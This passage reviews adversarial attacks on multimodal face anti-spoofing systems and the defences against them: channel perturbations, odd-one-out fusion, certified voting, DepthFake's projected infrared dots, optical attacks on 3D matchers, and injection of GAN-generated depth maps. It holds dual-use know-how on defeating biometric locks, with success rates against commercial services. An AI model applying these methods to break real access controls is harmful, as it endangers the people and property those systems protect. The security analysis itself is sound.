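A perturbation of 10 in both channels did slightly more damage than a perturbation of 20 in either one alone, which is roughly what the linear formula predicts for channels with similar weights. At 40, attacking colour alone did nearly as much damage as attacking both channels.

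The PGD attack may have been weaker than it should have been. With a budget of 10 on the colour image, one-step FGSM left 41.9% of the performance, while PGD left 52.8%. Repeated small steps should reduce performance at least as much as one large step, so PGD probably had too few steps or steps of the wrong size. Yu and colleagues also state that the combined network was as vulnerable as a single-channel one, but they report no figures for a single-channel network.

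Tian and Xu (2021) made that comparison in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*. Their network identifies musical instruments from a video frame and its sound. Without an attack, it was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a network given only the frame and 59.6% for one given only the sound. They then attacked the combined network with FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction.

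| Attack | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.0% | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| PGD | 13.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD with momentum | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

When the attacker changed only the sound, the combined network's accuracy fell to 6.7%, while a network that ignored the sound would still have been right 81.7% of the time. Adding sound improved accuracy by seven points in ordinary use but reduced it by 75 points under this attack. The test set had only 104 videos, but a larger one with 27 kinds of human activity gave the same pattern. Accuracy on that set was 72.4% without an attack, 3.9% with the sound perturbed and 1.6% with the picture perturbed.

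The weakness of the sum rule can explain this. The altered channel provides strong evidence for the wrong answer, and the rule does not limit how much that channel contributes.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that fusion helped. They trained networks to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), or both. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On 202 undisturbed scenes, the camera network scored 0.322 and the lidar network 0.238. A network that stacked both inputs at the first layer (early fusion) scored 0.361, and one that joined their features later scored 0.350. Both fusion networks also withstood attacks on one sensor better than the network that relied on that sensor alone. The advantage was especially large for early fusion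 when the attack covered the whole camera image.

The disagreement with Tian and Xu may come from differences in training and attack methods. Wang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch so that pretraining on photographs would not bias them towards the camera. They attacked the lidar by moving its measured points in space, but converting the points to a depth map and filling the gaps smoothed away part of the change. AVOD, an existing detector that uses a top-down view of the points and preserves each displacement, was much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. A lock's depth camera also fills gaps and filters noise, which might weaken a perturbation of the raw measurements before it reached the detector. An attacker who replaced the finished depth map would avoid this processing.

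Perturbation budgets for driving don't transfer directly to faces. In training, Wang and colleagues let image values change by up to 2 and lidar points move by up to 30 cm. An error of 30 cm is modest on a street, but it is ten times the distance a nose protrudes from the face.

The closest analogy to a colour and depth lock is the system in Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. It identifies objects with two networks of the same design, one for colour and one for depth, and merges their features at several layers. The system was about as vulnerable to perturbations of colour alone as to perturbations of colour and depth together. Zheng and colleagues compared how the layers within each network represent the same inputs, and found that the colour network's layers differed more from one another than the depth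 network's did. They conjecture that a network with more varied layers computes a more complicated function, with more weaknesses an attacker can exploit. But this is a correlation between two networks, and other differences between colour and depth could also explain the system's vulnerability to colour perturbations.

Depth can be the less robust channel. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a street-scene experiment in which perturbing either of two depth maps impaired car detection more than perturbing the colour image did. In the linear detector, the more vulnerable channel is the one with the larger product of perturbation budget and total weight, and the weights depend on training.

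### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds perturbed captures to the training data. At each step, the software perturbs captures to fool the current network, then trains the network on them with their correct labels. It then repeats the attack on the updated network. Because the attack uses the network's own gradients, this training prepares the network for an attacker with full knowledge of it, at least within the budgets used in training.

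Adversarial training of a network with several channels requires choosing which channels to perturb. Wang and colleagues first trained with perturbations of the camera image alone. The early-fusion network's precision on undisturbed scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The network also became much less robust to lidar attacks, and less robust even to camera attacks, except at perturbation budgets so large that every version did badly. Training on lidar attacks improved resistance to perturbations of the whole lidar scan but usually made camera attacks more effective.

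The linear detector suggests how training can shift the weakness from one channel to the other. If training on image attacks lowers the image's total weight from 30 to 15, an image attack with a budget of 0.04 shifts the score by only 0.6 and fails. But the detector may then rely more on depth to keep recognising spoofs. If the depth weights grow from 10 to 30, a depth attack with the same budget, which was harmless before, shifts the score by 1.2 and succeeds. An attacker who knows which channel the manufacturer hardened would attack the other one.

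Perturbing both channels in training avoided the worst of this. Early fusion became slightly more robust than the original network to perturbations of the whole camera image or the whole lidar scan. Late fusion remained less robust to camera attacks than its original version. Training worked better when Wang and colleagues confined the perturbations to the area around cars, usually even against attacks on the full image. The networks trained on unrestricted attacks had become overly conservative and drew very large boxes around cars. The equivalent in a spoof detector would presumably be rejecting too many live people.

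Mao and colleagues combined adversarial training with a module that suppresses high frequencies, meaning abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Their detector's accuracy stayed above 90% on unaltered captures and exceeded 80% on attacked ones. Filtering helps because adversarial perturbations often alternate from pixel to pixel. If four neighbouring pixels have weights 3, −2, 2 and −1, an attacker who can change each one separately by up to ε can shift the score by 8ε. If the filter replaces all four with their average, the attacker can only move them together, which shifts the score by at most 2ε.

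An attacker who knows about the filter will look for smooth perturbations. Mao and colleagues made the filter differentiable, so an attacker with full access can calculate gradients through it as easily as through the rest of the network. It is unclear from their abstract whether the 80% was measured against such an attack. Filtering also removes some of the fine texture that distinguishes a print or a screen from a real face. Neither the filter nor adversarial training checks whether the channels agree. Joint training covers attackers who change all channels within the budgets, but a mask can differ from a bare face by far more than any budget allows.

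### Looking for the channel that disagrees

If an attacker changes one channel out of three, the other two still describe the same scene, and their agreement could reveal the altered one. Yang and colleagues built a defence on this idea. They leave the networks that extract features from each channel unchanged and add an "odd-one-out" network that compares the features. For k channels, it estimates k + 1 probabilities: one for each channel being the altered one, and one for no alteration. The system also combines the features in k + 1 ways, one using all the channels and the others each omitting a different channel. It then averages these combinations, weighted by the probabilities.

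Applied to a lock with colour, depth and near-infrared, the odd-one-out network might assign a probability of 0.90 to an altered colour image. If the channels without colour give a liveness score of 0.10 and every combination that includes colour gives 0.80, the weighted result is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17. The lock refuses the spoof, although the colour image on its own looked alive. (The actual method averages features instead of scores, but the principle is the same.)

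One test used street scenes, each with a colour image, a lidar depth map and a depth map computed from two cameras. The PGD attacks used ten steps and a budget of 16 out of 256 in the chosen channel. The table gives the average precision for cars, in percent.

| Method | No attack | Colour attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features joined, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
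| Learned channel weights, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked channel left out from the start | n/a | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

In the first row, the two untouched channels did not compensate for the altered one, even though each pair scored above 90% on this measure when the network had no third input. The odd-one-out method recovered most of the loss while training only 3% of the system's parameters. On kitchen videos with pictures, motion and sound, ordinary fusion identified the verb for 59.0% of actions without an attack and for at most 0.2% when any one channel was perturbed. The defence raised accuracy under attack to between 46.5% and 48.5%.

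The attacks in these tests used full knowledge of the defence, which makes the results much stronger evidence than a test with old adversarial examples. But they ran for only ten steps, and a longer search from several starting points might have found better attacks. Attackers could also break ordinary fusion without any information about the other channels or the fusion, because perturbations made against a single-channel network transferred to the combined one. Transfer attacks on face matchers have been improving. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a method that attacks many versions of a substitute matcher, saved at different stages of training, to find perturbations that do not depend on the quirks of any one version.

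The odd-one-out network works better when the channels have more in common. In street scenes, where all three channels show the same objects, it recognised 96.2% of unaltered captures as unaltered and found the altered channel in 93.5% to 98.2% of attacks. In the kitchen videos, it recognised only 66.8% of unaltered clips as unaltered. These errors did no harm there because the system only gave one channel less weight, but a lock that rejected every capture the network flagged would, at the same error rate, turn away a third of legitimate users.

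The experiment changed either the colour image or the stereo depth map and kept the other clean. This is realistic for an attacker who replaces a file, but less so for one who alters the scene, because the depth map is computed from camera images and a sticker on a car could disturb both.

When a system has only colour and depth channels, a disagreement between them does not show which one is false. Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more channels with one under attack, and leave attacks on several channels to future work. A driverless car must choose one channel and keep going, but a lock can deny entry whenever the channels conflict. Denying entry is also safer with three channels, because discarding the odd one out might remove the only channel that detected the spoof. For example, the colour and near-infrared cameras can both record a face when shown a flat laser print,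 while the depth camera records a flat surface.

An attacker can exploit this by making two channels agree. If the altered colour and near-infrared images both show a live face, the unaltered depth map becomes the outlier. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.90 to the depth map having been altered, the score without depth is 0.95, and the other combinations score 0.60. The result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.92, and the lock opens. An attacker who controls all the channels and keeps them consistent leaves no outlier to find. The defence still forces the attacker to make the altered channels agree, but how difficult that is for faces remains untested.

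### Rejecting unusual captures

A system can reject a capture that looks unlike the training data instead of correcting it. Zheng and colleagues calculate the centre of each class in the space of combined colour and depth features. When the network assigns an object to a class, the detector measures how far the object's features lie from that class's centre and rejects the object if the distance exceeds a threshold β. For example, an attacked picture of a cup might be classified as a ball even though its features lie far from those of typical balls.

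An attacker who knows of the detector can search for a perturbation that minimises

(score of the true class − score of the desired class) + λ × (distance from the desired class's centre),

where λ controls how much the distance matters. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks designed to get around their detector and report that it still improved robustness, and that it did better than adversarial training. Their patch attacks altered only the colour image, because changing depth in the real world would require building objects. The untouched depth features probably kept many attacked captures away from the centre. An attacker who could also change depth could move both sets of features towards it.

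For a spoof detector, the centre would have to represent live faces, which vary with age, glasses, expression and lighting. A tight threshold would reject unusual faces, and a loose one would make attacks easier. A good mask seen through several sensors may also lie closer to the centre than the face of an honest user with a beard and thick glasses. In such cases, distance from the centre is a poor guide to whether a capture is genuine.

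### Guarantees within a budget

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budgets can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows and however consistent the channels are. For the linear detector, the formula for the largest shift provides this proof. With budgets of 0.02 in both channels, the shift cannot exceed 0.02 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.8, so a spoof that scores 1.0 below the threshold is certain to fail.

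Deep networks have no such simple formula, but voting can provide a bound. MMCert, a certified defence for models with several input channels, repeatedly selects random elements, such as pixels, from each channel, runs the network on each selection and takes the most common answer. The bound assumes a limit on how many elements the attacker changes in each channel, but not on how much each element changes. MMCert's published tests cover road scenes and emotion recognition, but not face authentication.

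A simplified version of the argument shows where the guarantee comes from. Let the colour image and the depth map have 12,544 pixels each, and let every vote use 100 random pixels from each of them. If the attacker changes r₁ colour pixels and r₂ depth pixels, the probability that a vote includes none of them is about

q = (1 − r₁/12,544)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − r₂/12,544)¹⁰⁰.

Those votes cannot change, so the attack can alter at most a fraction 1 − q of the votes. With ten altered pixels in each channel, q is 0.85, so at most 15% of the votes can change. If 90% of the votes for the unaltered capture were "spoof", at least 75% still are after the attack, and the decision does not change. If the attacker changes only the colour image, the same guarantee holds for 20 altered pixels.

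The guarantee holds only up to about 30 altered pixels per channel, or 0.25% of each image. Selecting fewer pixels for the network would raise this limit but cause more errors on unattacked images. Attacks that alter more pixels may still fail, but the guarantee does not cover them. A pair of printed glasses covers hundreds of pixels, and a mask or a pattern of light projected onto the face can change nearly every pixel of the face.

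## Attacks that forge the image and the depth together

Most of the perturbation experiments assumed that an attacker could write new values into both channels. In practice, the attacker has to get a false image and a false depth map into the system, and both must show the same face in the same place. There are three ways to do this, with quite different requirements.

One way to forge both is to make a single object, such as a good mask, that matches the victim's face in every channel. The channels then agree because all the sensors measure the same surface. The attacker needs the shape of the victim's face as well as its appearance, but doesn't need to know how the sensors or the software work. *UiAs*, whose masks unlocked phones and tablets in 64% of attempts on average, assumes that an attacker can reconstruct the shape from photographs found online.

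An attacker can also send each sensor its own false signal and align the signals on one target. For example, a photograph can supply the image while projected light supplies the depth. The attacker doesn't need a sculpted face but must understand how the depth camera works, stand at the device and keep the signals aligned.

The third way is an injection attack. The forged image and depth map are easy to align, because a depth map generated from a photograph already matches it pixel by pixel, but the attacker needs access to the software or to its connection with the sensors.

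### A photograph with a false shape

DepthFake, an attack by Wu and colleagues, starts from one ordinary photograph of the victim and forges an image and depth that match. A neural network estimates the distance from the camera to every point on the face. Its training penalizes errors around the eyes, nose and mouth more heavily, because those regions matter most for a convincing shape.

A structured-light camera calculates depth from the shift of each infrared dot. Wu and colleagues ran this calculation backwards to find where each dot would have landed on the victim's real face, then projected the altered pattern onto the flat photograph. The camera located the dots correctly, but its software treated them as coming from the camera's own projector and so calculated the relief of a face. The researchers also altered the photograph to raise its liveness score in the image check, and aligned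 it with the dots so that both channels showed the eyes, nose and mouth in the same places.

The attack assumes that the attacker has a photograph of the victim, can set up in front of the device, and owns a depth camera of the same model as the target's, which reveals the fixed dot pattern. It also assumes that the attacker receives the image check's confidence score while preparing the photograph. Forging the depth requires no feedback from the target.

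The assumption about the confidence score is the hardest to meet, since a wall-mounted lock normally shows only whether it opened. Wu and colleagues suggest preparing the photograph on a substitute model instead, but leave this to future work. They also leave open how to attack products that combine depth with a near-infrared image rather than a colour one.

The DepthFake paper tested its attack on 50 people, 10 of them volunteers and 20 from each of two face datasets. Three commercial services checked 1,000 frames per person. The table gives the share of frames that passed the depth check and the share that passed both the depth and image checks.

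| Service | Depth, all groups | Both, all groups | Depth, volunteers | Both, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% | 68.3% | 61.1% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% | 98.5% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the services, the false depth passed in 79.4% of frames. The joint rate, for passing both checks, is 59.4% in the abstract, 57.4% in the body, and 57.3% when calculated from the three averages in the table. These averages count the group of ten volunteers as much as each group of 20. Weighting every person equally gives a joint rate of 54.7% and hardly changes the depth rate.

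Differences of this size mean little, because results vary even at the same settings. For the volunteers, the paper reports two sets of results from Baidu's service, presumably from separate rounds. The depth rates are 68.3% and 64.5%, and the joint rates are 61.1% and 63.8%.

The joint attack did better on volunteers than on the datasets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to poor photographs in the datasets. In further tests, blurred or steeply turned photographs lowered the joint success rate but not the depth success rate. Room lighting had almost no effect on the forged depth, because the dots are infrared.

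Baidu's service looks the most robust in the table, but it also had the strictest default settings. When Wu and colleagues set all three services to the same numerical thresholds, Tencent's accepted the fewest attacks in every group. That ranking is also uncertain, because the same score may not mean the same thing on different services.

### The missing image-only rate

Adding the image check lowered the success rate by about 18 to 28 percentage points, depending on the service. We cannot tell from the results whether the attack fooled the two checks independently, because the paper does not report how often the image passed regardless of depth. For Tencent's service, the depth passed in 73.3% of frames and both passed in 55.5%. Independence would require the image to pass in 55.5/73.3 = 75.7% of frames. The actual rate could be anywhere from 55.5%, if the image passed only when the depth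 did, to 55.5 + 26.7 = 82.2%, if it also passed in every frame where the depth failed.

| Service | Image-only rate if independent | Possible image-only rates | Correlation at the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 75.7% | 55.5% to 82.2% | 0.67 to −0.28 |
| Baidu Cloud | 69.8% | 48.0% to 79.2% | 0.65 to −0.35 |
| 3DiVi | 71.4% | 68.5% to 72.5% | 0.30 to −0.13 |

The range is narrow only for 3DiVi's service, because its depth check accepted nearly everything. All three ranges include independence, positive correlation and negative correlation.

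Even these ranges hold only if the false depth passed equally often with and without the image attack. Wu and colleagues believe it passed less often with the image attack, because aligning the dots with the photograph distorted the projection. Part of the lower joint rate may therefore come from worse depth maps, in which case the image check stopped fewer attacks than the difference suggests.

For the volunteers, attacks on Tencent's service passed both checks as often as they passed the depth check alone. The altered photographs must have passed in practically every frame in which the false depth passed, so the image check added no protection. On Baidu's service, the two rates were also identical in all three groups at the most lenient common setting, ranging from 91% to 96%.

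### From a frame to an open door

Wu and colleagues also tested full logins with the ten volunteers. Every service detected a face in every attack, and the matcher, which compared only colour images, accepted every attack that had passed the spoof detector. The attack's success rate against the whole system therefore equalled its success rate against the spoof detector.

The researchers also attacked a commercial access-control device of a kind that airports, metro stations and banks in China use. The paper mentions five users in one place and ten in another, but its results list ten. On average, 61.2% of frames passed, with rates for individual victims ranging from 45.5% to 82.0%. Each victim had 1,000 frames, so chance alone could not explain such large differences. The precision of the average therefore depends on the number of victims (ten) rather than the number of frames (10,000), and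 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 69%.

A device that opens on a single accepted frame would have opened for all ten attacks. Some devices require several accepted frames in a row, and the longest run in each attack lasted between 6 and 26 frames. Six of the ten attacks would have met a requirement of ten consecutive frames, and none would have met a requirement of 30. These runs are about as long as they would be if each frame passed or failed independently at the pass rate for that victim. At a pass rate of 61%, the longest run in 1,000 independent frames would typically be about 13.

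Requiring more consecutive frames to pass is therefore an easy way to hinder this version of the attack, but it also rejects more honest users. If a live face passes in 99% of frames, it passes in 30 consecutive frames only 74% of the time. A steadier projection would also produce longer runs of passing frames.

It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the DepthFake attack on newer devices. The 2023 tests did not include phones, although Wu and colleagues name Apple's Face ID as an example of a system that uses structured light.

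### Light that changes whose face it is

If the matcher also compared the shape of the face, DepthFake's false depth map would also have to match the victim's. It might, because it is an estimate of the victim's own face, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Projected light can fool such matchers too, as Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, showed. They attacked systems that project stripes instead of dots. The brightness of the stripes rises and falls smoothly, and the projector moves them sideways in N equal steps while the camera takes a picture at each step. From a pixel's brightness I in each picture, the software calculates its position within a stripe, called the phase:

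φ = arctan[Σ Iₙ sin(2πn/N) / Σ Iₙ cos(2πn/N)].

The phase and the stripe number show which part of the projected pattern lit the pixel, and the software uses this to calculate the depth. With four pictures and brightnesses of 150, 100, 50 and 100, the top sum is 100 − 100 = 0 and the bottom sum is 150 − 50 = 100, so the phase is zero. Steady light, such as a lamp that adds 20 to all four pictures, changes neither sum. But light that varies with the pattern can cause errors. If it adds 20 to the second picture only, the top sum becomes 20 and the phase about 11 degrees, so the software calculates the wrong depth.

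One version of the attack alters the stripes that the system projects, which requires control of its projector. The other adds light from a second projector and targets systems that use a neural network to recover the face's shape from a single picture. In both, an optimisation procedure searches for small changes that make the matcher choose the wrong person. The procedure simulates how skin reflects the light and applies random head movements so that the result does not depend on an exact pose.

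In simulations with five matchers, Li and colleagues report average success rates of 95% for evasion and 47% for impersonation of a randomly chosen person. Impersonation rates ranged from 26% to 62% across the matchers. In these tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the matcher. Evasion attacks optimised against one matcher succeeded only 17% to 54% of the time against another. The physical experiments mainly provide examples of distorted faces, so these percentages do not measure how often the attack would work with a person in front of a real camera.

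These systems had no colour channel, and an ordinary camera would still capture the attacker's own face. To fool a lock that required a match in both colour and depth, the attacker would also need the colour matcher to accept that face as the victim's. None of these studies forged a colour identity and a depth identity together, though combining the two attacks might be one way to do it.

### One patch for visible light and heat

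An attacker does not need a projector if the object itself produces the false signal in each channel. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes such an object, designed to hide vehicles and pedestrians from detectors that use visible and thermal images. It shows how one surface can carry two different adversarial patterns, though the study does not involve faces.

The patch consists of several materials. Their colours form the pattern in visible light. Their emissivity, meaning how strongly a surface radiates heat compared with a perfect radiator, forms the pattern in the thermal image. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface with emissivity ε and absolute temperature T radiates

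j = εσT⁴,

where σ is a constant. If two materials at the same temperature have emissivities of 0.9 and 0.2, one radiates 4.5 times as much as the other, and this ratio stays the same on a cold day. Huang and colleagues therefore expect the pattern to be more stable than one that depends on heating or cooling.

However, a surface that emits little heat also reflects more heat from its surroundings. If the surroundings have temperature Tₛ, the difference that a thermal camera records between the two materials is roughly

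(ε₁ − ε₂) σ (T⁴ − Tₛ⁴).

For a face at 34°C in a room at 20°C, this comes to about 60 watts per square metre, compared with 353 if one ignores reflection. The pattern disappears when the object and its surroundings are at the same temperature. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the reflection but argue that emission dominates in typical driving conditions, when the object is warmer than its surroundings.

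A search procedure chose the patch's position, shape and materials. The patch had a success rate of 64% to 86% against five detectors on three datasets, compared with 2% to 17% for random patches. In simulated snow, desert and night scenes, its success rate was 54% to 59%. All of these results come from datasets and simulation.

Another test measured the channels separately for two detectors. Against one of them, YOLOv5, the patch succeeded in 64.2% of cases in visible light and 76.8% in infrared. When the researchers replaced the material properties with an arbitrary brightness pattern, the rates fell to 36.3% and 17.4%. The paper does not report how often both channels failed together. That rate cannot exceed 64.2%, but the main results for YOLOv5 range from 72% to 86%, so they must measure something else or come from different conditions.

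The patch also succeeds if the detector misses the car, whatever else it detects. To open a face-recognition lock, a single object would have to look like a live face in both the image and the depth data, and its image would have to match a particular person.

### Depth maps that no camera recorded

In an injection attack, the attacker only has to produce a plausible file instead of deceiving the depth camera. *Demonstrating the Vulnerability of RGB-D based Face Recognition to GAN-generated Depth-map Injection* (Chiesa, Galdi and Dugelay, 2021) tested how difficult that is using a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. One generated depth maps from photographs, and the other tried to distinguish them from real ones. Training required only 700 pairs of photographs and depth maps.

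The spoof detector came from earlier work on light-field cameras, which record the direction of incoming light and can calculate depth from it. The detector compares the pattern of depth at 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, with those of live faces. Its training data contained no spoofs, but it rejected every flat print and screen in the test and 99% of photographs wrapped around a cylinder.

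Chiesa and colleagues then replaced the recorded depth maps of the same spoof photographs with generated ones. The detector accepted all of these pairs, as well as every pair made from ordinary face photographs in two other datasets, one of which was recorded with a different camera and showed 50 other people. The generated maps were least accurate around the nose and eyes, but the errors were too small to change the detector's decisions.

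The detector clearly failed, but it was rather simple. It used 68 smoothed depth values and not the photograph, so it could not detect traces of paper or a screen. A detector that examined the whole depth map might have found signs of the generator. The researchers also supplied the files directly and did not break into a device, so the experiment shows what happens after a successful intrusion but not how hard the intrusion is.

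One proposed defence is to train a detector to distinguish real depth maps from generated ones, though its proposers expect this to become harder as generators improve. In *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication*, Kawachi and Matsuura (2026) tested a defence of this kind on rooms instead of faces. In place authentication, a device proves that it is at an enrolled location by submitting the geometry of its surroundings. The attacker generates the depth from public photographs of the place.

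The device turns points in the image into points in space, using the measured depth and the focal length of its camera. The server converts them back into image points with the focal length it has on record. If an attacker has guessed the focal length, the points do not return to where they started. For a point u pixels from the centre of the image,

u′ = u × (recorded focal length / guessed focal length).

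If the guessed camera value is about 5% too high, a point 200 pixels from the centre comes back at 190. Depth cancels out of the formula, so the check can detect a wrong guess about the camera but not a generated depth map.

Kawachi and Matsuura measured the detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. Guessing gives 0.5. With estimated camera parameters, the AUC was at least 0.997 for all three depth generators. With the exact parameters, it fell to between 0.54 and 0.61.

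Generated depth could still sometimes be detected because it tends to fit the real room less well. A server can check the fit by rotating and shifting the enrolled points to match the new ones as closely as possible, then measuring the distances that remain. After retraining on attackers who knew the exact parameters and also imitated the device's rounding, the detector reached an AUC of 0.70 for one generator and 0.82 for another, which is better than guessing but far too low for a lock.

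Applying this method to faces would require a stored depth map of the enrolled person, which a lock that matches only colour would not otherwise need. Facial movements such as smiling also change the distances between points, so legitimate users would probably show larger differences than an unchanged room would.

### Randomness against false dots

DepthFake works partly because the depth camera always projects the same pattern. Wu and colleagues propose choosing a random pattern for each capture. The attacker would then have to detect the new pattern, then compute and project a matching false one before the capture ended. If a device chose among eight patterns independently in each of four frames, an attacker who guessed would get all four right once in 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts on average.

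They did not test this defence, which would need a projector that can change its pattern. An attacker who could read each pattern quickly enough could still respond. A simpler variant would switch the projector off at random moments, when any dots the camera still records come from another source. This variant would also need testing, especially against an attacker who can detect when the projector switches off.

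They also propose checking how much of the scene contains depth data. A small projector can cover a face but not the whole view, so valid depth in only one patch would be suspicious. This check is also untested. A person in front of a distant or very dark background may produce the same pattern, and an attacker could cover a larger area.

Comparing the image with the depth is unlikely to expose attacks that forge both together. Some detectors estimate depth from the image and compare it with the measured depth. This exposes an ordinary photograph, because the sensor measures a flat surface where the image suggests a face. But DepthFake derives its false depth from the photograph, so the estimate and the measurement should agree. Odd-one-out learning has the same difficulty because the two channels are consistent.

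### Unpredictable light

Randomness has a better test record in visible light. In Liu, Tai and colleagues (2019), in *Aurora Guard*, the screen of a phone flashes a random sequence of colours and brightnesses while the camera films the face. The brightness F of a point on a matt surface is

F = ρ(a + k l·n),

where ρ is how much light the point reflects, a the room light and k the strength of the flash. The product l·n is large where the surface faces the screen and small where it turns away. Subtracting one frame from another removes the room light:

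(F₁ − F₂)/(k₁ − k₂) = ρ l·n.

On a face, l·n changes from the forehead to the side of the nose, while on a flat photograph it is almost constant. (The paper drops ρ from the result, but ρ should remain, so the light and dark areas of a print could still imitate some relief.) A neural network estimates a depth map from these differences and classifies the face as live or fake. Another part of the network estimates the sequence of flashes, which the system compares with the one it sent.

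The comparison is meant to stop replays. A video of a live person filmed under such flashes shows genuine relief and can pass the liveness decision, but it contains an old flash sequence. Liu and colleagues played five such videos 3,000 times each, and the system accepted three of the 15,000 attempts. They also compared the method with a structured-light camera on difficult prints, screen videos and projected faces, with 100 attempts for each type. Each system accepted only one attempt, which used a cut-out paper photograph. Zero acceptances in 100 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true acceptance rate of 3%.

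Liu and colleagues did not test the method against projected infrared dots. The random sequence alone would probably not stop DepthFake, because the photograph is really there and reflects each flash as it comes. The shape estimate is the greater obstacle, since DepthFake forges relief only in infrared and the photograph remains flat in visible light. The attacker would have to alter the photograph so that it also fooled this estimate under changing light. (Tencent's laboratory developed Aurora Guard, but the attacks on Tencent Cloud targeted a detector that works from single captures, so they are no evidence against it.)

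Other attackers may be able to respond to a challenge in real time. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that someone using a reflected image could adjust it during the challenge. An injection attacker could add the right reflections to a fake video if the software is fast enough. Tests that replay fixed videos do not cover either attack.

### Authenticating the sensor

To stop injections, the camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each capture, and the software can reject data without a valid one. The signature must also cover a fresh random number from the software, or an attacker could resubmit an old capture with its valid signature.

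Kawachi and Matsuura point out that a tamper-resistant sensor does not stop their attack, which replaces the depth map after it leaves the sensor but before the software converts it into 3D points. If the device signed only those points, it would sign the forged geometry. The hardware has to protect the whole path from the sensor to the conversion. Such protection makes this particular injection impossible by assumption, but they did not test any hardware that provides it.

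A signature would not stop DepthFake or a mask. The depth camera itself records the false dots, so its signature on the resulting depth map would be valid. Random dot patterns make it harder to deceive the camera, but they would not stop an attacker who can replace the finished depth map, because that attacker does not have to project any dots.
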